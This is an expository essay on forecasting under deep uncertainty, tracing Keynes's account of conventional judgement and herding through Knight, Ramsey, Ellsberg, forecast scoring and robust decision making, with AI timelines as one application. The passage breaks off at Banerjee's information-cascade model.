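# Forecasting under deep uncertainty: present trends, prevailing opinion and herding in long-run predictions

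## What Keynes said about predicting the distant future

Forecasting under deep uncertainty means trying to predict events when people do not know, or cannot agree on, the model or the probabilities that apply. Examples include predicting the price of a metal in twenty years or the arrival of a technology that nobody has built yet. The British economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937) that people facing such questions rely on present conditions, prevailing opinion and one another, partly to look rational.

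The article replies to four critics of Keynes's 1936 book, *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, and is mostly about money and interest rates. It discusses forecasting because Keynes thought earlier economists had wrongly assumed that every risk could be calculated. He allowed that their theory might work very well in a world where people consumed goods soon after producing them, but he thought it fit wealth badly, because people accumulate wealth for results at a distant and sometimes indefinite date.

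Keynes then gave examples in increasing order of uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, since anyone can work out the odds from the wheel. Life expectancy is slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. His most uncertain examples were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the social position of private wealth-owners in 1970. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about these matters, and that there is no scientific basis for calculating any probability.

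A calculable probability here means a number derived by an agreed method from frequencies or a trusted model. Keynes argued that no such method supports a figure like 30 per cent for the chance of a war, though other theorists of probability dispute this. He was not calling these events unlikely. He had distinguished "very uncertain" from "improbable" in a footnote to the 1936 book, and the European war came about two and a half years after the article.

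People have to make decisions even when they can't know how things will turn out. A mining company, for example, must either sink a shaft or not. Keynes thought that people therefore overlook their ignorance and act as if they had done a sound Benthamite calculation, adding up every advantage and disadvantage multiplied by its probability. He then asked how they manage this while saving their faces "as rational, economic men", and answered with three techniques.

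### The three techniques

Keynes said that people treat the present as a better guide to the future than "a candid examination of past experience" would justify. They largely ignore changes whose character they cannot foresee. Suppose a planner at a mining company in 1937 needs a copper price for 1957. The planner writes down the 1937 price, perhaps without believing it, because there is no reason to choose any other number. People who study forecasting use this kind of no-change forecast as a baseline. A looser version assumes that the present rate of growth, rather than the present level, will continue.

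**Accepting existing opinion.** Until something new and relevant turns up, people assume that current prices and output sum up future prospects correctly. The planner could look at what investors pay for shares in copper mines, work out the copper price that would justify those share prices, and use it in the plan. This is fine if the investors made a judgement about copper, since the planner hasn't made one.

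Keynes said that people who think their own judgement worthless fall back on the judgement of the rest of the world, which may be better informed. Suppose a firm's planner privately expects the price of copper to double, but switches to a flat price after finding that nine rival firms are all planning on one. The rivals may well know something. But if each of them reasoned the same way, all ten firms now agree on a forecast that none of them reached by its own judgement. Keynes called an opinion formed this way, with each person trying to copy the others, a conventional judgement.

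In practice the techniques overlap, but they require different information. A forecaster who has never seen anyone else's forecast can still rely too heavily on the present, while copying requires knowing, or at least guessing, what other people think.

In chapter 12 of his 1936 book, Keynes called it foolish to attach great weight to very uncertain matters. He thought it reasonable to be guided by facts one feels fairly sure of, even if they bear less directly on the question. But he objected that people give the existing situation more weight in their long-term expectations than its relevance justifies. The economist Sheila Dow (2019) argues in *Risk and uncertainty* that if the present and the past were reliable guides, people could quantify the risk, so anyone who adopts the convention of relying on them is to some extent ignoring uncertainty.

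### The convention, and how it breaks

Keynes describes the habit more fully in Chapter 12. Investors, he wrote, tacitly agree to assume that the existing state of affairs will continue indefinitely, except where they have specific reasons to expect a change. They know from long experience that this is most unlikely, but they act on the assumption anyway and treat the market's present valuation as uniquely correct given what everybody knows.

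While it lasts the convention is calming. An investor who trusts it has to worry only about news in the near future, because he can sell before much else happens. He "need not lose his sleep" over having no idea what his shares will be worth in ten years. (This works for one investor at a time. Somebody always has to own the railway.)

In the 1937 article Keynes argued that opinion with so flimsy a foundation is liable to "sudden and violent changes". If the mining company bases its plan on a geologist's survey, the plan should change when the survey does, and by a corresponding amount. But if the company bases its plan on those of nine rivals, who base theirs on each other's, one firm's change of mind can move all ten, since none of them has its own view of copper to set against it. In chapter 12 Keynes wrote that a conventional valuation has "no strong roots of conviction" to hold it steady.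 A cause that makes little real difference to an investment's prospects can therefore move its price a long way.

Keynes's examples of such causes are anecdotes, and he gave no share-price data for them. He wrote that shares in American ice companies were said to sell for more in summer, when profits were seasonally high, than in winter, and that a bank holiday might add several million pounds to the market value of the British railways. These are good illustrations because any investor could have seen the summer or the holiday coming on a calendar.

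Later writers have applied the idea to bigger events. Robert Skidelsky (2026), in *Keynes for Our Times*, repeats the 1937 passage and attributes the financial crisis of 2008 and the rush for cash early in the COVID pandemic to the same flight from commitment when conventions fail. Dow reads the crisis that began in 2007 in a similar way, but she says the trigger was evidence of default on subprime mortgages, which was real news about the assets in question. The crisis is therefore a good example of abrupt revision, but a weaker one of revision without cause. A clear case for Keynes would require evidence that prices fell by more than the news warranted, which neither author tries to measure.

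Keynes also qualified his claim, warning readers not to conclude that everything depends on "waves of irrational psychology" and saying that long-term expectation is often steady. This is sensible, but it makes the claim harder to test, because both a long calm and a crash fit it. The claim can be proved wrong only if someone specifies which changes in expectations count as unexplained.

### Beauty contests and reputations

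Keynes thought that professional investors mostly tried to profit by guessing how the market would value shares, rather than by correcting everyone else's errors. Suppose an investor believes that a share's prospective yield justifies a price of 30, and the share costs 25. If the investor also believes that the market will value it at 20 in three months, buying now is not sensible, even if the long-term estimate is sound.

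He compared this to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. Since everyone is trying to match the average, each competitor has to guess "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", rather than pick the faces they find prettiest or even those that average opinion finds prettiest. Keynes believed that some people carried this reasoning to the fourth and fifth degrees and beyond. Economists have since turned the contest into formal games.

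Competitors in the newspaper contest conform for a different reason from the one in the 1937 list. The mining planner copied rivals because they might know more about copper. Even an excellent judge of faces would have to set that judgement aside in the contest, because the prize depends on agreeing with the other competitors. Agreement among people in the planner's position can carry some information about copper, depending on how many of them did any independent work, but agreement among the contestants shows what they expect each other to choose and perhaps little about the faces.

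Reputation gives people a further reason to follow prevailing opinion. Keynes observed that where a committee, a board or a bank manages the money, an investor who follows his own long-term judgement will look eccentric and rash. Success only confirms his colleagues' belief that he is rash, and if he fails in the short run he will get little mercy. The worldly-wise lesson, Keynes concluded, is that it is "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". He was writing about long-term investors, but the same incentive could apply to anyone whose employer can compare his forecasts with other people's.

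Keynes did not think everybody gives in to these pressures. He said that some serious-minded people invest on their best long-term estimates, and that it makes a vast difference to a market whether they or the game-players have more influence. Which group has more influence is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between fields.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The American economist Frank Knight had drawn a similar distinction sixteen years earlier, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics, as when an insurer covers ten thousand houses against fire. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is "in a high degree unique".

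He also remarks that the distinction makes no practical difference to behaviour in a single decision. A person turns an opinion into the form "*a* successes in *b* trials" and then feels towards it as towards any other probability. So a listener cannot tell from "70 per cent" alone whether it is based on any frequency. He adds that even true uncertainties show some regularity when grouped, and that one way to group them is by the person who makes the judgements. One forecaster's judgements about a war, an election and a copper price can therefore go in a single record, even if the events have nothing else in common.

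Dow notes that Knight drew a sharp line between risk and uncertainty, while for Keynes uncertainty came in degrees, as the sequence from roulette to copper suggests. For Keynes, people could sometimes say that one event was more probable than another without having a number for either.

The term "deep uncertainty" is more recent. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy, took the phrase from a talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow and supplied their own definition. By that definition people face deep uncertainty when the analysts don't know at least one of the following things, or when those involved in the decision disagree about it:

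- the right models of how the system works
- the probability distributions for the key variables in those models
- how to value the possible outcomes

Experts who disagree about which model is right face deep uncertainty as a group, even if each of them feels sure of their own.

Lempert and colleagues also question Keynes's view that the need to act pushes people into behaving as if they had a calculation. In the RAND method, analysts generate hundreds to millions of computer scenarios and look for near-term policies that do reasonably well across most of them. People who use it can act without first settling on a best guess, although they still have to choose which scenarios count as plausible.

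### Scoring a forecast

Testing whether forecasters do what Keynes described requires comparing their forecasts with what happened. One standard is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70 per cent if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which she gave a 70 per cent chance of rain.

The most common score comes from the US Weather Bureau. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed averaging the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes:

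$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{r}(f_{ij}-E_{ij})^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of forecasts, $r$ is the number of possible outcomes, and $f_{ij}$ is the probability that forecast $i$ gave to outcome $j$. The term $E_{ij}$ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

Brier's example has ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who knew only that figure and said "30 per cent" every time would score $(0.3-1)^2 + (0.7-0)^2 = 0.98$ on each wet occasion and $(0.3-0)^2 + (0.7-1)^2 = 0.18$ on each dry one, for an average of $(3 \times 0.98 + 7 \times 0.18)/10 = 0.42$. The actual forecaster, who varied the probabilities between occasions, scored 0.19 (lower is better). The constant forecaster would be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell a wet day from a dry one, so calibration alone is weak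 evidence of skill.

For yes-or-no questions, many later writers count only the squared gap for the event itself, which halves every score. On that scale, the two scores are 0.21 and about 0.1, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they thought. Under his score, a forecaster does best on average by stating her real probabilities, whatever her colleagues say. In Keynes's newspaper contest, the payoff depends on the other competitors. This large difference in incentives is one reason not to assume that Keynes's account of investors applies to everyone who makes predictions. Brier's score also requires a known outcome, so a forecast of the price of copper in twenty years can't be scored until then.

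### From investors to forecasters

Herding means moving a stated forecast towards other people's forecasts by more than the information in them justifies. Suppose a forecaster's independent impression, the estimate she would give before adjusting for what others believe, is that an event will happen around 2060, and she then learns that ten other people say 2040. Moving most of the way to 2040 may be right if the ten worked separately and carefully, but if nine of them copied the tenth, the same move gives one person's opinion the weight of ten. Anti-herding is the opposite error, where a forecaster moves further from the consensus than her own information justifies, for instance to stand out.

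Herding pulls a forecast towards the prevailing opinion, which may be too early or too late. This matters for AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or impact. Ideally, an AI timeline is a full probability distribution, which might give a 10 per cent chance by one year and a 50 per cent chance by a later one. AI forecasters face the conditions on Keynes's list, including an invention whose course nobody can predict from past frequencies.

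Still, Keynes was describing people who buy and sell assets. A researcher who fills in a questionnaire may never see the other answers and earns nothing by matching them. It is a hypothesis that forecasters behave like his investors, and three kinds of observation would support it.

Forecasts may agree more closely than their accuracy justifies. Suppose twenty analysts put the copper price in ten years within 10 per cent of one another, while past forecasts of that length usually missed by 40 per cent. If the analysts were making independent errors of that size, their forecasts would be spread about as widely. Such close agreement means that their errors have a common source. That source could be copying, but twenty people who read the same statistics will also miss in the same direction. Telling the two apart requires forecasts made before and after people saw each other's numbers, or forecasts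 from groups with different reasons to conform.

Forecasts might also give undue weight to the present, which can be tested by what Keynes called a "candid examination of past experience." A no-change forecast can be the best single guess available. It is a mistake if a better method was available, or if the forecaster puts a narrow range around today's value even though the historical record shows large changes over periods of the same length.

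The third observation would be that forecasters abruptly revise their predictions together when no news explains the change, like the summer rise in ice shares. This is the hardest to establish, because an investigator who looks for news after the fact can nearly always find some. If AI timelines all shorten in the month after a striking technical result, the forecasters may have copied each other, or each may have read about the result and drawn the same conclusion.

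## Whether long-run events have probabilities that can be calculated

Whether forecasters are wrong to rely on present conditions or on each other's forecasts depends on whether a better method exists. Copying a colleague's estimate of the chance of a European war is a mistake if a sound method could calculate that chance, but it may be as good as any alternative if there is no such method. In 1937 Keynes claimed that nobody can calculate such chances. His claim came from a theory of probability he had published in 1921, which other theorists have disputed since the 1920s.

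### Why a probability may be unavailable

Unlike Knight's fire insurer, forecasters of distant events may have no group of similar cases to count. They may also have too many groups to choose from. A new copper mine can be grouped with all mines, with copper mines, or with the same firm's other mines, and the failure rates of these groups may differ a good deal. The historian Edward Gibbon used mortality tables to work out his own chances of survival. Keynes remarked that a visit from a doctor would have made the figures useless, because Gibbon would then have known something about himself that the tables left out.

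A long record also loses its value when the process behind it changes. Suppose the mining planner has a century of copper prices, but most of them date from before anyone wired houses for electricity. Those prices are excellent evidence about the earlier market, but that market no longer exists. Keynes warned that stable frequencies "are not very common, and cannot be assumed lightly".

Sometimes nobody has thought of the outcome that matters. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde illustrate this with roulette in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*. A European wheel has 37 pockets, and an American wheel has one more, marked 00. A gambler who is playing on an American wheel but has never heard of one will give each of the 37 results she knows a chance of 1 in 37. Her probabilities add up to 1 and break no rule, but they leave nothing for 00. She differs from a gambler who knows about 00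 but wrongly thinks this wheel is European, since that gambler could correct herself by checking the wheel. A forecaster can always add a line for "something else", but she has to choose its probability without knowing what it contains.

A forecast can also change the thing it predicts. Suppose that high forecasts lead firms to dig more copper mines, so that the price in twenty years will be 200 minus half of whatever price forecasters publish today. If they publish 200, the price will be 100. A forecaster could still publish about 133 and be right, but she would need to model how firms react to forecasts as well as the copper market itself.

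Whether more data would help a forecaster depends on which of these problems she has. It might help her decide which group a mine belongs to, but no number of past spins on a European roulette wheel would have revealed the extra pocket on an American one.

### Probabilities without numbers

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes treated probability as a logical relation, the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion. He thought that two rational people with the same evidence should believe the conclusion to the same degree, but that this degree was not always a number. A thunderstorm, for example, makes a walker less likely to get home alive, but by no definite amount. He also thought that people sometimes cannot even rank the possibilities. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and a walker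 may as well decide arbitrarily whether to take an umbrella.

Although insurers seem willing to quote a rate for anything, Keynes argued that a premium only puts a ceiling on an event's probability, because an underwriter only has to believe that the premium exceeds the risk. His example was the rates that Lloyd's of London quoted in August 1912 for insurance against each candidate's winning the American presidential election: 60 per cent for Woodrow Wilson, 30 for William Taft and 20 for Theodore Roosevelt. These add up to 110, so a broker who sold equal amounts of all three policies would make a profit of 10 whoever won, and would need little or no opinion about the election.

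Keynes found another example in *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), in which a finalist in a newspaper beauty competition sued because the organiser had not given her a fair opportunity to attend the final selection. There were 50 finalists and 12 prizes, so one of the appeal judges put the average chance at about one in four. Keynes thought this was rough justice, because the figure didn't reflect the organiser's tastes, which would decide the winners, or the fact that readers had voted the woman first in her district. The judge got his number by leaving out evidence he couldn't measure. Forecasters who rely on a base rate (the frequency in some group of past cases) do the same, often for good reasons.

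Keynes also separated the probability of a conclusion from the amount of relevant evidence behind it, which he called weight. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and another holds them in an unknown proportion, with each ball as likely to be black as white. The chance of drawing a white ball is a half for both urns, but that figure has more weight for the first. Keynes wrote in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes* that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but "it will always increase its 'weight'". More evidence can rightly make a forecaster less sure of a date if it rules out the middle of her range and leaves both ends.

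Keynes doubted that this idea had much practical significance, and he could find no principle for deciding when to stop gathering evidence and act. The difficulty remains in forecast scoring, where a forecaster who says "50 per cent" after a year of study gets the same Brier score as one who guesses the same figure.

### Equal ignorance and unequal answers

People with no evidence either way often treat the possibilities as equally likely. Keynes called this the principle of indifference and showed that it leads to contradictions. These arise in simple cases, such as estimating the date of a long-run event.

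Suppose a forecaster knows only that some invention will arrive between 10 and 100 years from now, and wants the chance that it arrives within 20. If she spreads her probability evenly over the years, the answer is

$$\frac{20-10}{100-10} = 11\%.$$

But she could equally well say that she knows nothing about the speed of progress. If speed is one divided by the number of years, it lies between 0.01 and 0.1, and arrival within 20 years requires a speed of at least 0.05. Spreading her probability evenly over speeds gives

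$$\frac{0.1-0.05}{0.1-0.01} = 56\%.$$

The median of her forecast moves from 55 years to about 18. She could also treat every doubling of the waiting time as equally likely, which gives a probability of 30 per cent. Her answers differ even though she has learned nothing new about the invention.

Choosing between the two answers requires a view about how inventions happen, and the principle was supposed to work without one. A forecaster who considers years the natural unit for a date has a reason to prefer the first answer, but one who imagines a fixed amount of work done at an unknown pace has an equally natural reason to use speed.

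The same problem arises with categories. Keynes imagined someone who knows nothing about the size of any country and is guessing where a man lives. By the principle, the man is as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France, so he is twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But if the guesser had started with the British Isles as one category, the two would have been equally likely. Similarly, a forecaster who lists five ways for a war to begin and one way for peace to last could put the chance of war at five in six by treating all six as equally likely.

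If a forecaster knows only that the invention is 10 to 100 years away, the chance that it arrives within 20 years could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The figures of 11, 30 and 56 per cent all come from assumptions the forecaster added.

### Reading probabilities from bets

Keynes's younger Cambridge colleague Frank Ramsey thought the trouble lay in looking for a logical relation at all. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), he wrote that he could not perceive the relations Keynes described, and he suspected that other people couldn't either, since they agreed so little about them. He proposed treating probability as a person's degree of belief, measured by how far the person would act on it.

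His example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks, without being sure, that one road is right. He sets off along it and sees somebody across the fields whom he could ask. The more confident he is, the less distance he will walk to do so. If $d$ is the greatest distance he would go, $f(d)$ the cost of going that far, $r$ the value of arriving at the right place and $w$ the value of arriving at the wrong one, then his degree of belief that he is on the right road is

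$$p = 1 - \frac{f(d)}{r-w}.$$

Suppose that arriving at the right place is worth 100 more to him than arriving at the wrong one, and that he would make a detour to ask the way only if the inconvenience were no more than 20 on the same scale. Asking is then worth exactly 20 to him, so he sees a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. His degree of belief that he is right is 80 per cent, even if he has never thought of a number.

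Betting odds are the more familiar way to measure how strongly a person believes something. Ramsey thought the method sound but inexact, because an extra pound matters less to a rich person, some people enjoy betting and others dislike it, and the offer of a bet may itself change the person's opinion. He therefore built his theory on choices between whole outcomes rather than on sums of money. Bets about the year 2100 have a further drawback, since most people old enough to make them will die before they are settled.

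Ramsey argued that degrees of belief have to obey the laws of probability to be consistent. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance that an invention will arrive by 2050 and a 60 per cent chance that it won't. At those odds she should be willing to pay £60 for a ticket worth £100 if it arrives, and £60 for a ticket worth £100 if it doesn't. She pays £120, collects £100 and loses £20 whatever happens. Anyone who had bought all three election policies from Keynes's broker at Lloyd's would have been in the same position.

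The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed a similar approach independently in 1931. The American statistician Leonard Savage extended it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He showed that if a person's choices satisfy seven conditions, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, and the person chooses as if maximising expected utility with those probabilities. On this view, anyone who has to decide whether to mine copper has probabilities for its price in twenty years.

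This is a strong reply to the claim that distant events have no probabilities, but a much weaker one to the claim that nobody can calculate them. One forecaster may give an invention a 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 and another 95 per cent, and each can be consistent in their own beliefs. Ramsey accepted this. He was glad to drop the principle of indifference from formal logic, and he wrote that a person's initial expectations may be anything he likes, within the limits of consistency. But he also said that people want their beliefs to fit the facts and not just each other, and he thought this needed a different kind of logic, concerned with which habits of reasoning lead to the truth.

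A person can state a probability that doesn't deserve trust. Bets can show, at least roughly, whether a person has a probability in mind. Whether to trust it depends on things like how similar forecasts have turned out and whether the method behind them suits the question. Keynes was too sweeping if he meant that probabilities for distant events are meaningless, but consistency alone does not provide the agreed method that he said was missing.

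### Ellsberg's urn

The American economist Daniel Ellsberg found a case in which people's choices do not seem to reveal any probability at all. In the version that Econport, a teaching site for economics experiments, describes, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player wins $100 if a ball of the right colour comes out. These are the four possible bets:

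| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, yet many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they prefer the bet whose odds they know.

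No single probability $b$ for black fits both choices. The chance of red is 1/3, so someone who prefers red to black must think $b$ is less than 1/3. The chance of "black or yellow" is 2/3 and the chance of "red or yellow" is $1-b$, so someone who prefers "black or yellow" must think $b$ is more than 1/3.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximately. He had questioned people informally rather than in a controlled experiment, but his main point did not depend on how many chose this way. Savage had asked readers to test his conditions by considering whether they wished to obey them, and Ellsberg replied that some thoughtful people, on reflection, did not.

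Savage's defenders can point out that the yellow column gives no reason to prefer one bet to the other, because yellow pays nothing on either bet in the first choice and $100 on either bet in the second. Anyone who chooses red the first time should therefore choose "red or yellow" the second time. This is a good argument, and many people see its appeal but still don't want to change their choices.

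The argument from certain loss assumes that a person will buy and sell a bet at the same price, so it does not settle the matter. Suppose a cautious player would pay at most $20 for a ticket on black and would sell one for no less than $50. A bookmaker who bought a ticket from her and sold it back would lose at least $30. But her caution can also make her miss a good bet. If she has the same limits for yellow and looks at each ticket separately, she will turn down a black ticket and a yellow ticket at $30 each. Together they cost $60 and have a two-in-three chance of paying $100, so they are worth about $67 on average.

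One way to describe such a player is with an imprecise probability, a range or set of probabilities instead of a single figure. Here the chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3. If she judges each bet by its worst case, red is worth $33 and black nothing, while "black or yellow" is worth $67 and "red or yellow" only $33, which explains both choices. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out the conditions under which people choose by such a worst-case rule. Keynes had come close to the idea of imprecise probability in 1921, when he allowed that people might give some probabilities only upper and lower limits.

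For a distant event, a range of probabilities is often a more honest answer than a single number, but a forecaster can also use a wide range, such as 5 to 95 per cent, to avoid being proved wrong. When the ranges for two events overlap, a decision-maker can't always tell which event is more likely, so she needs a further rule, such as judging each option by its worst case.

### Are precise numbers any use?

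The British economists John Kay and Mervyn King revived Keynes's side of the argument in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They distinguish uncertainty that people can resolve, by looking something up or using a known probability distribution, from radical uncertainty, which neither method can resolve. One of their examples is the 2011 American raid on a compound in Pakistan. President Obama's advisers gave him probabilities from around 40 to 95 per cent that Osama bin Laden was there, and Obama said it was fifty-fifty. Kay and King think such figures distracted from the decision. They would rather have advisers ask "What is going on here?", build the best account they can and let others challenge it.

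The advisers' disagreement is a good reason to distrust any one of their numbers. But the numbers made the disagreement easy to see. If the advisers had all said "probably", Obama might have thought they agreed.

Vague words can do harm. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recall in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff put its chance of success at about 30 per cent. The Chiefs wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as encouragement.

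Friedman and colleagues also tested whether precise figures carry information. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasts answered 380 questions on topics such as elections and nuclear tests. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a broad category, to imitate the vaguer language that analysts use, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. A two-category scale corresponds roughly to phrases like "we judge", a three-category scale to low, medium and high confidence, and a seven-category scale to terms running from "remote" to "almost certain". The table gives the median loss of accuracy. "Superforecasters" are people the tournament team identified as the top 2 per cent in a given year.

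| Categories after rounding | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 1.2% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Three | 7.3% | 3.6% | 54.7% |
| Two | 22.1% | 9.9% | 141.7% |

Rounding increased the superforecasters' errors by such large percentages partly because their scores were already close to zero. If somebody gives 98 per cent to an event that happens, the squared error is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to the midpoint of the top seventh, about 93 per cent, raises the error to 0.0051, which is nearly thirteen times as large but still tiny. Untrained people working alone lost almost no accuracy when their forecasts were rounded to seven categories. But all the groups did worse with two or three categories, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the numbers carry no information.

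The forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say that their data cannot describe forecasts several years ahead. The questions also had to be precise enough for someone to judge the answer afterwards, which excluded anything nobody had thought to ask. Kay and King could accept every figure in the table and say that it concerns a different kind of problem. They would have more trouble using that defence for the bin Laden case, which concerned a present fact. Friedman and colleagues did not test judgements about present facts, but they expected analysts to find it easier to be precise about these than about forecasts, because the future adds uncertainty.

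For decades ahead the question is open, and only scored forecasts at that range could answer it.

### Extreme events

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, has a different complaint about forecasting tournaments. In a 2022 article, he and two co-authors argued that tournaments are no guide to events like pandemics, where a few huge cases cause most of the harm. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* on behalf of the research programme that had produced the superforecasters.

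They said it was never meant for such events. The tournament used questions that could be settled soon and that experts thought had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of coming true. They conceded that their methods of improving forecasts may help less as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested superforecasters on extreme risks. Some of Friedman and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When Friedman and colleagues changed the scoring rule to penalise confident mistakes more heavily, rounding off the most extreme probabilities improved ordinary forecasters' scores.

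But Tetlock and colleagues also argued that people who want to guard against catastrophe need probabilities. Someone can tell a frightening story about almost any technology, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. A government that cannot guard against every such danger has to decide which ones are too improbable to act on, and that decision is a probability judgement even if the government never writes down a number.

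In their rejoinder, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, replied that the chance of crossing a threshold is a poor guide to the harm on the other side. Let $P_K$ be the probability that a war kills more than $K$ people. The contribution of such wars to expected deaths is

$$G_K = K P_K + \int_K^\infty P_x\,dx.$$

The first term counts $K$ deaths for every war that passes the threshold. The integral adds the deaths beyond $K$ and may be much larger. In an invented case, the chance of more than a million deaths is 1 per cent, so the first term is 10,000. Suppose that beyond the threshold the probability falls in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$, where a smaller $\alpha$ means that enormous wars are less rare. The second term is then 5,000 if $\alpha$ is 3, but 100,000 if $\alpha$ is 1.1. Two forecasters who agree on the 1 per cent could therefore differ sevenfold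 about total expected deaths. Taleb and colleagues put $\alpha$ for wars and pandemics well below 1, where the formula gives an infinite expected number of deaths. Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, but the expected number would still depend almost entirely on the largest wars, about which there is least evidence.

Their mathematics is right, and it is a serious objection to treating the probability of a war as a measure of its danger. It is a weaker objection to a forecast of whether something will happen by a given date, because the probability is what such a forecast is meant to give. People who forecast dates still need to be careful with averages. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an invention will never arrive cannot give an average arrival date, but she can give the date by which she thinks it is as likely as not to have arrived.

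Taleb and colleagues also asked whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 per cent would affect any practical decision. The tournament results cannot settle this, because the tournaments measured accuracy and not the quality of decisions. Sometimes the increase would make no difference, but it would matter if someone would choose differently once the chance passed 16 per cent. It is therefore useful to know the probabilities at which decisions would change.

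### Deciding without agreed probabilities

Robust decision making, the RAND method that Lempert and colleagues described in 2003, is partly a way to look for these turning points. For the mining company it might go like this:

1. The managers list the plans open to them, the things they don't know, and what would count as success.
2. Analysts work out how each plan would do in a large number of plausible futures.
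3. For each future, they calculate every plan's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future.
4. They pick a plan with small regret in most futures, and look for the conditions under which it does badly.
5. They try to change the plan so that it copes with those conditions, and test it again.
6. The managers see what remains of the trade-off, and ask how likely the bad conditions would have to be to justify a different plan.

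The table below uses three futures instead of thousands. All the figures are invented. Each cell gives the profit in thousands of pounds, with the regret in brackets.

| Plan | Copper price halves | Price stays flat | Price doubles | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dig the full shaft now | −40 (40) | 10 (0) | 100 (0) | 40 |
| Dig a small shaft, expand later | −10 (10) | 5 (5) | 70 (30) | 30 |
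| Don't dig | 0 (0) | 0 (10) | 0 (100) | 100 |

The small shaft has the lowest worst-case regret, although it is not the best plan in any of the three futures. The managers can choose it without agreeing on any probabilities.

They can also work backwards. Suppose they all accept a 40 per cent chance of a flat price. The full shaft then has a higher expected profit than the small one only if the chance of a halving is below one third. If one manager puts that chance at 10 per cent and another at 25, they can stop arguing, because both figures favour the full shaft. If one says 25 per cent and the other 45, they know they disagree about whether the chance is below one third.

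The method still depends on judgement. If the managers leave out the future in which the price halves, the full shaft has no regret and is clearly the best choice. Whoever decides that a halving is too far-fetched to include has more or less chosen the plan, and has made the kind of unspoken probability judgement that Tetlock and colleagues described. The method also can't include a future that nobody has imagined, though a plan that is cheap to change may do better in one.

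The Bank of England began publishing fan charts of inflation in 1996, when Mervyn King was its chief economist. A fan chart shows a range of future paths in shaded bands. The Bank explained the bands by asking readers to imagine today's economic circumstances occurring on 100 occasions, with inflation lying within the darkest band on 30 of them. Because those occasions were imaginary, the bands expressed the Bank's judgement, although the chart looked like a summary of a long record.

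In April 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting and recommended that it drop the fan charts and make more use of scenarios. He objected largely because readers could get little useful information from the charts, so he was not simply endorsing Keynes's view that such probabilities cannot be calculated. In May 2025 the Bank published two scenarios beside its main forecast. In one, cautious households spent less and inflation was lower. In the other, wages and prices kept inflation higher for longer. European Central Bank staff had similarly published a mild and a severe pandemic scenario alongside their baseline in June 2020.

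Scenarios make it easier to see what the forecast depends on and how a bank might respond if the forecast proves wrong. But an investor pricing a ten-year bond still has to decide how much weight to give each scenario. If the bank does not provide weights, she may well take them from the current market price, which is the second of Keynes's three techniques.

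## Models of why forecasters copy one another

A mining planner may copy the copper price that nine rivals forecast because they know more than he does, because his employer will forgive a mistake that everyone made, or because his pay depends on agreeing with them. Economists have modelled each of these motives, mostly since 1990. All three lead to agreement, but in some of the models the planner gives his best forecast, while in others he gives a number he doesn't quite believe.

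### Information cascades

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, describes 100 people who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. They all know that restaurant A has a 51 per cent chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. People can see which restaurant earlier diners chose, but not their tips.

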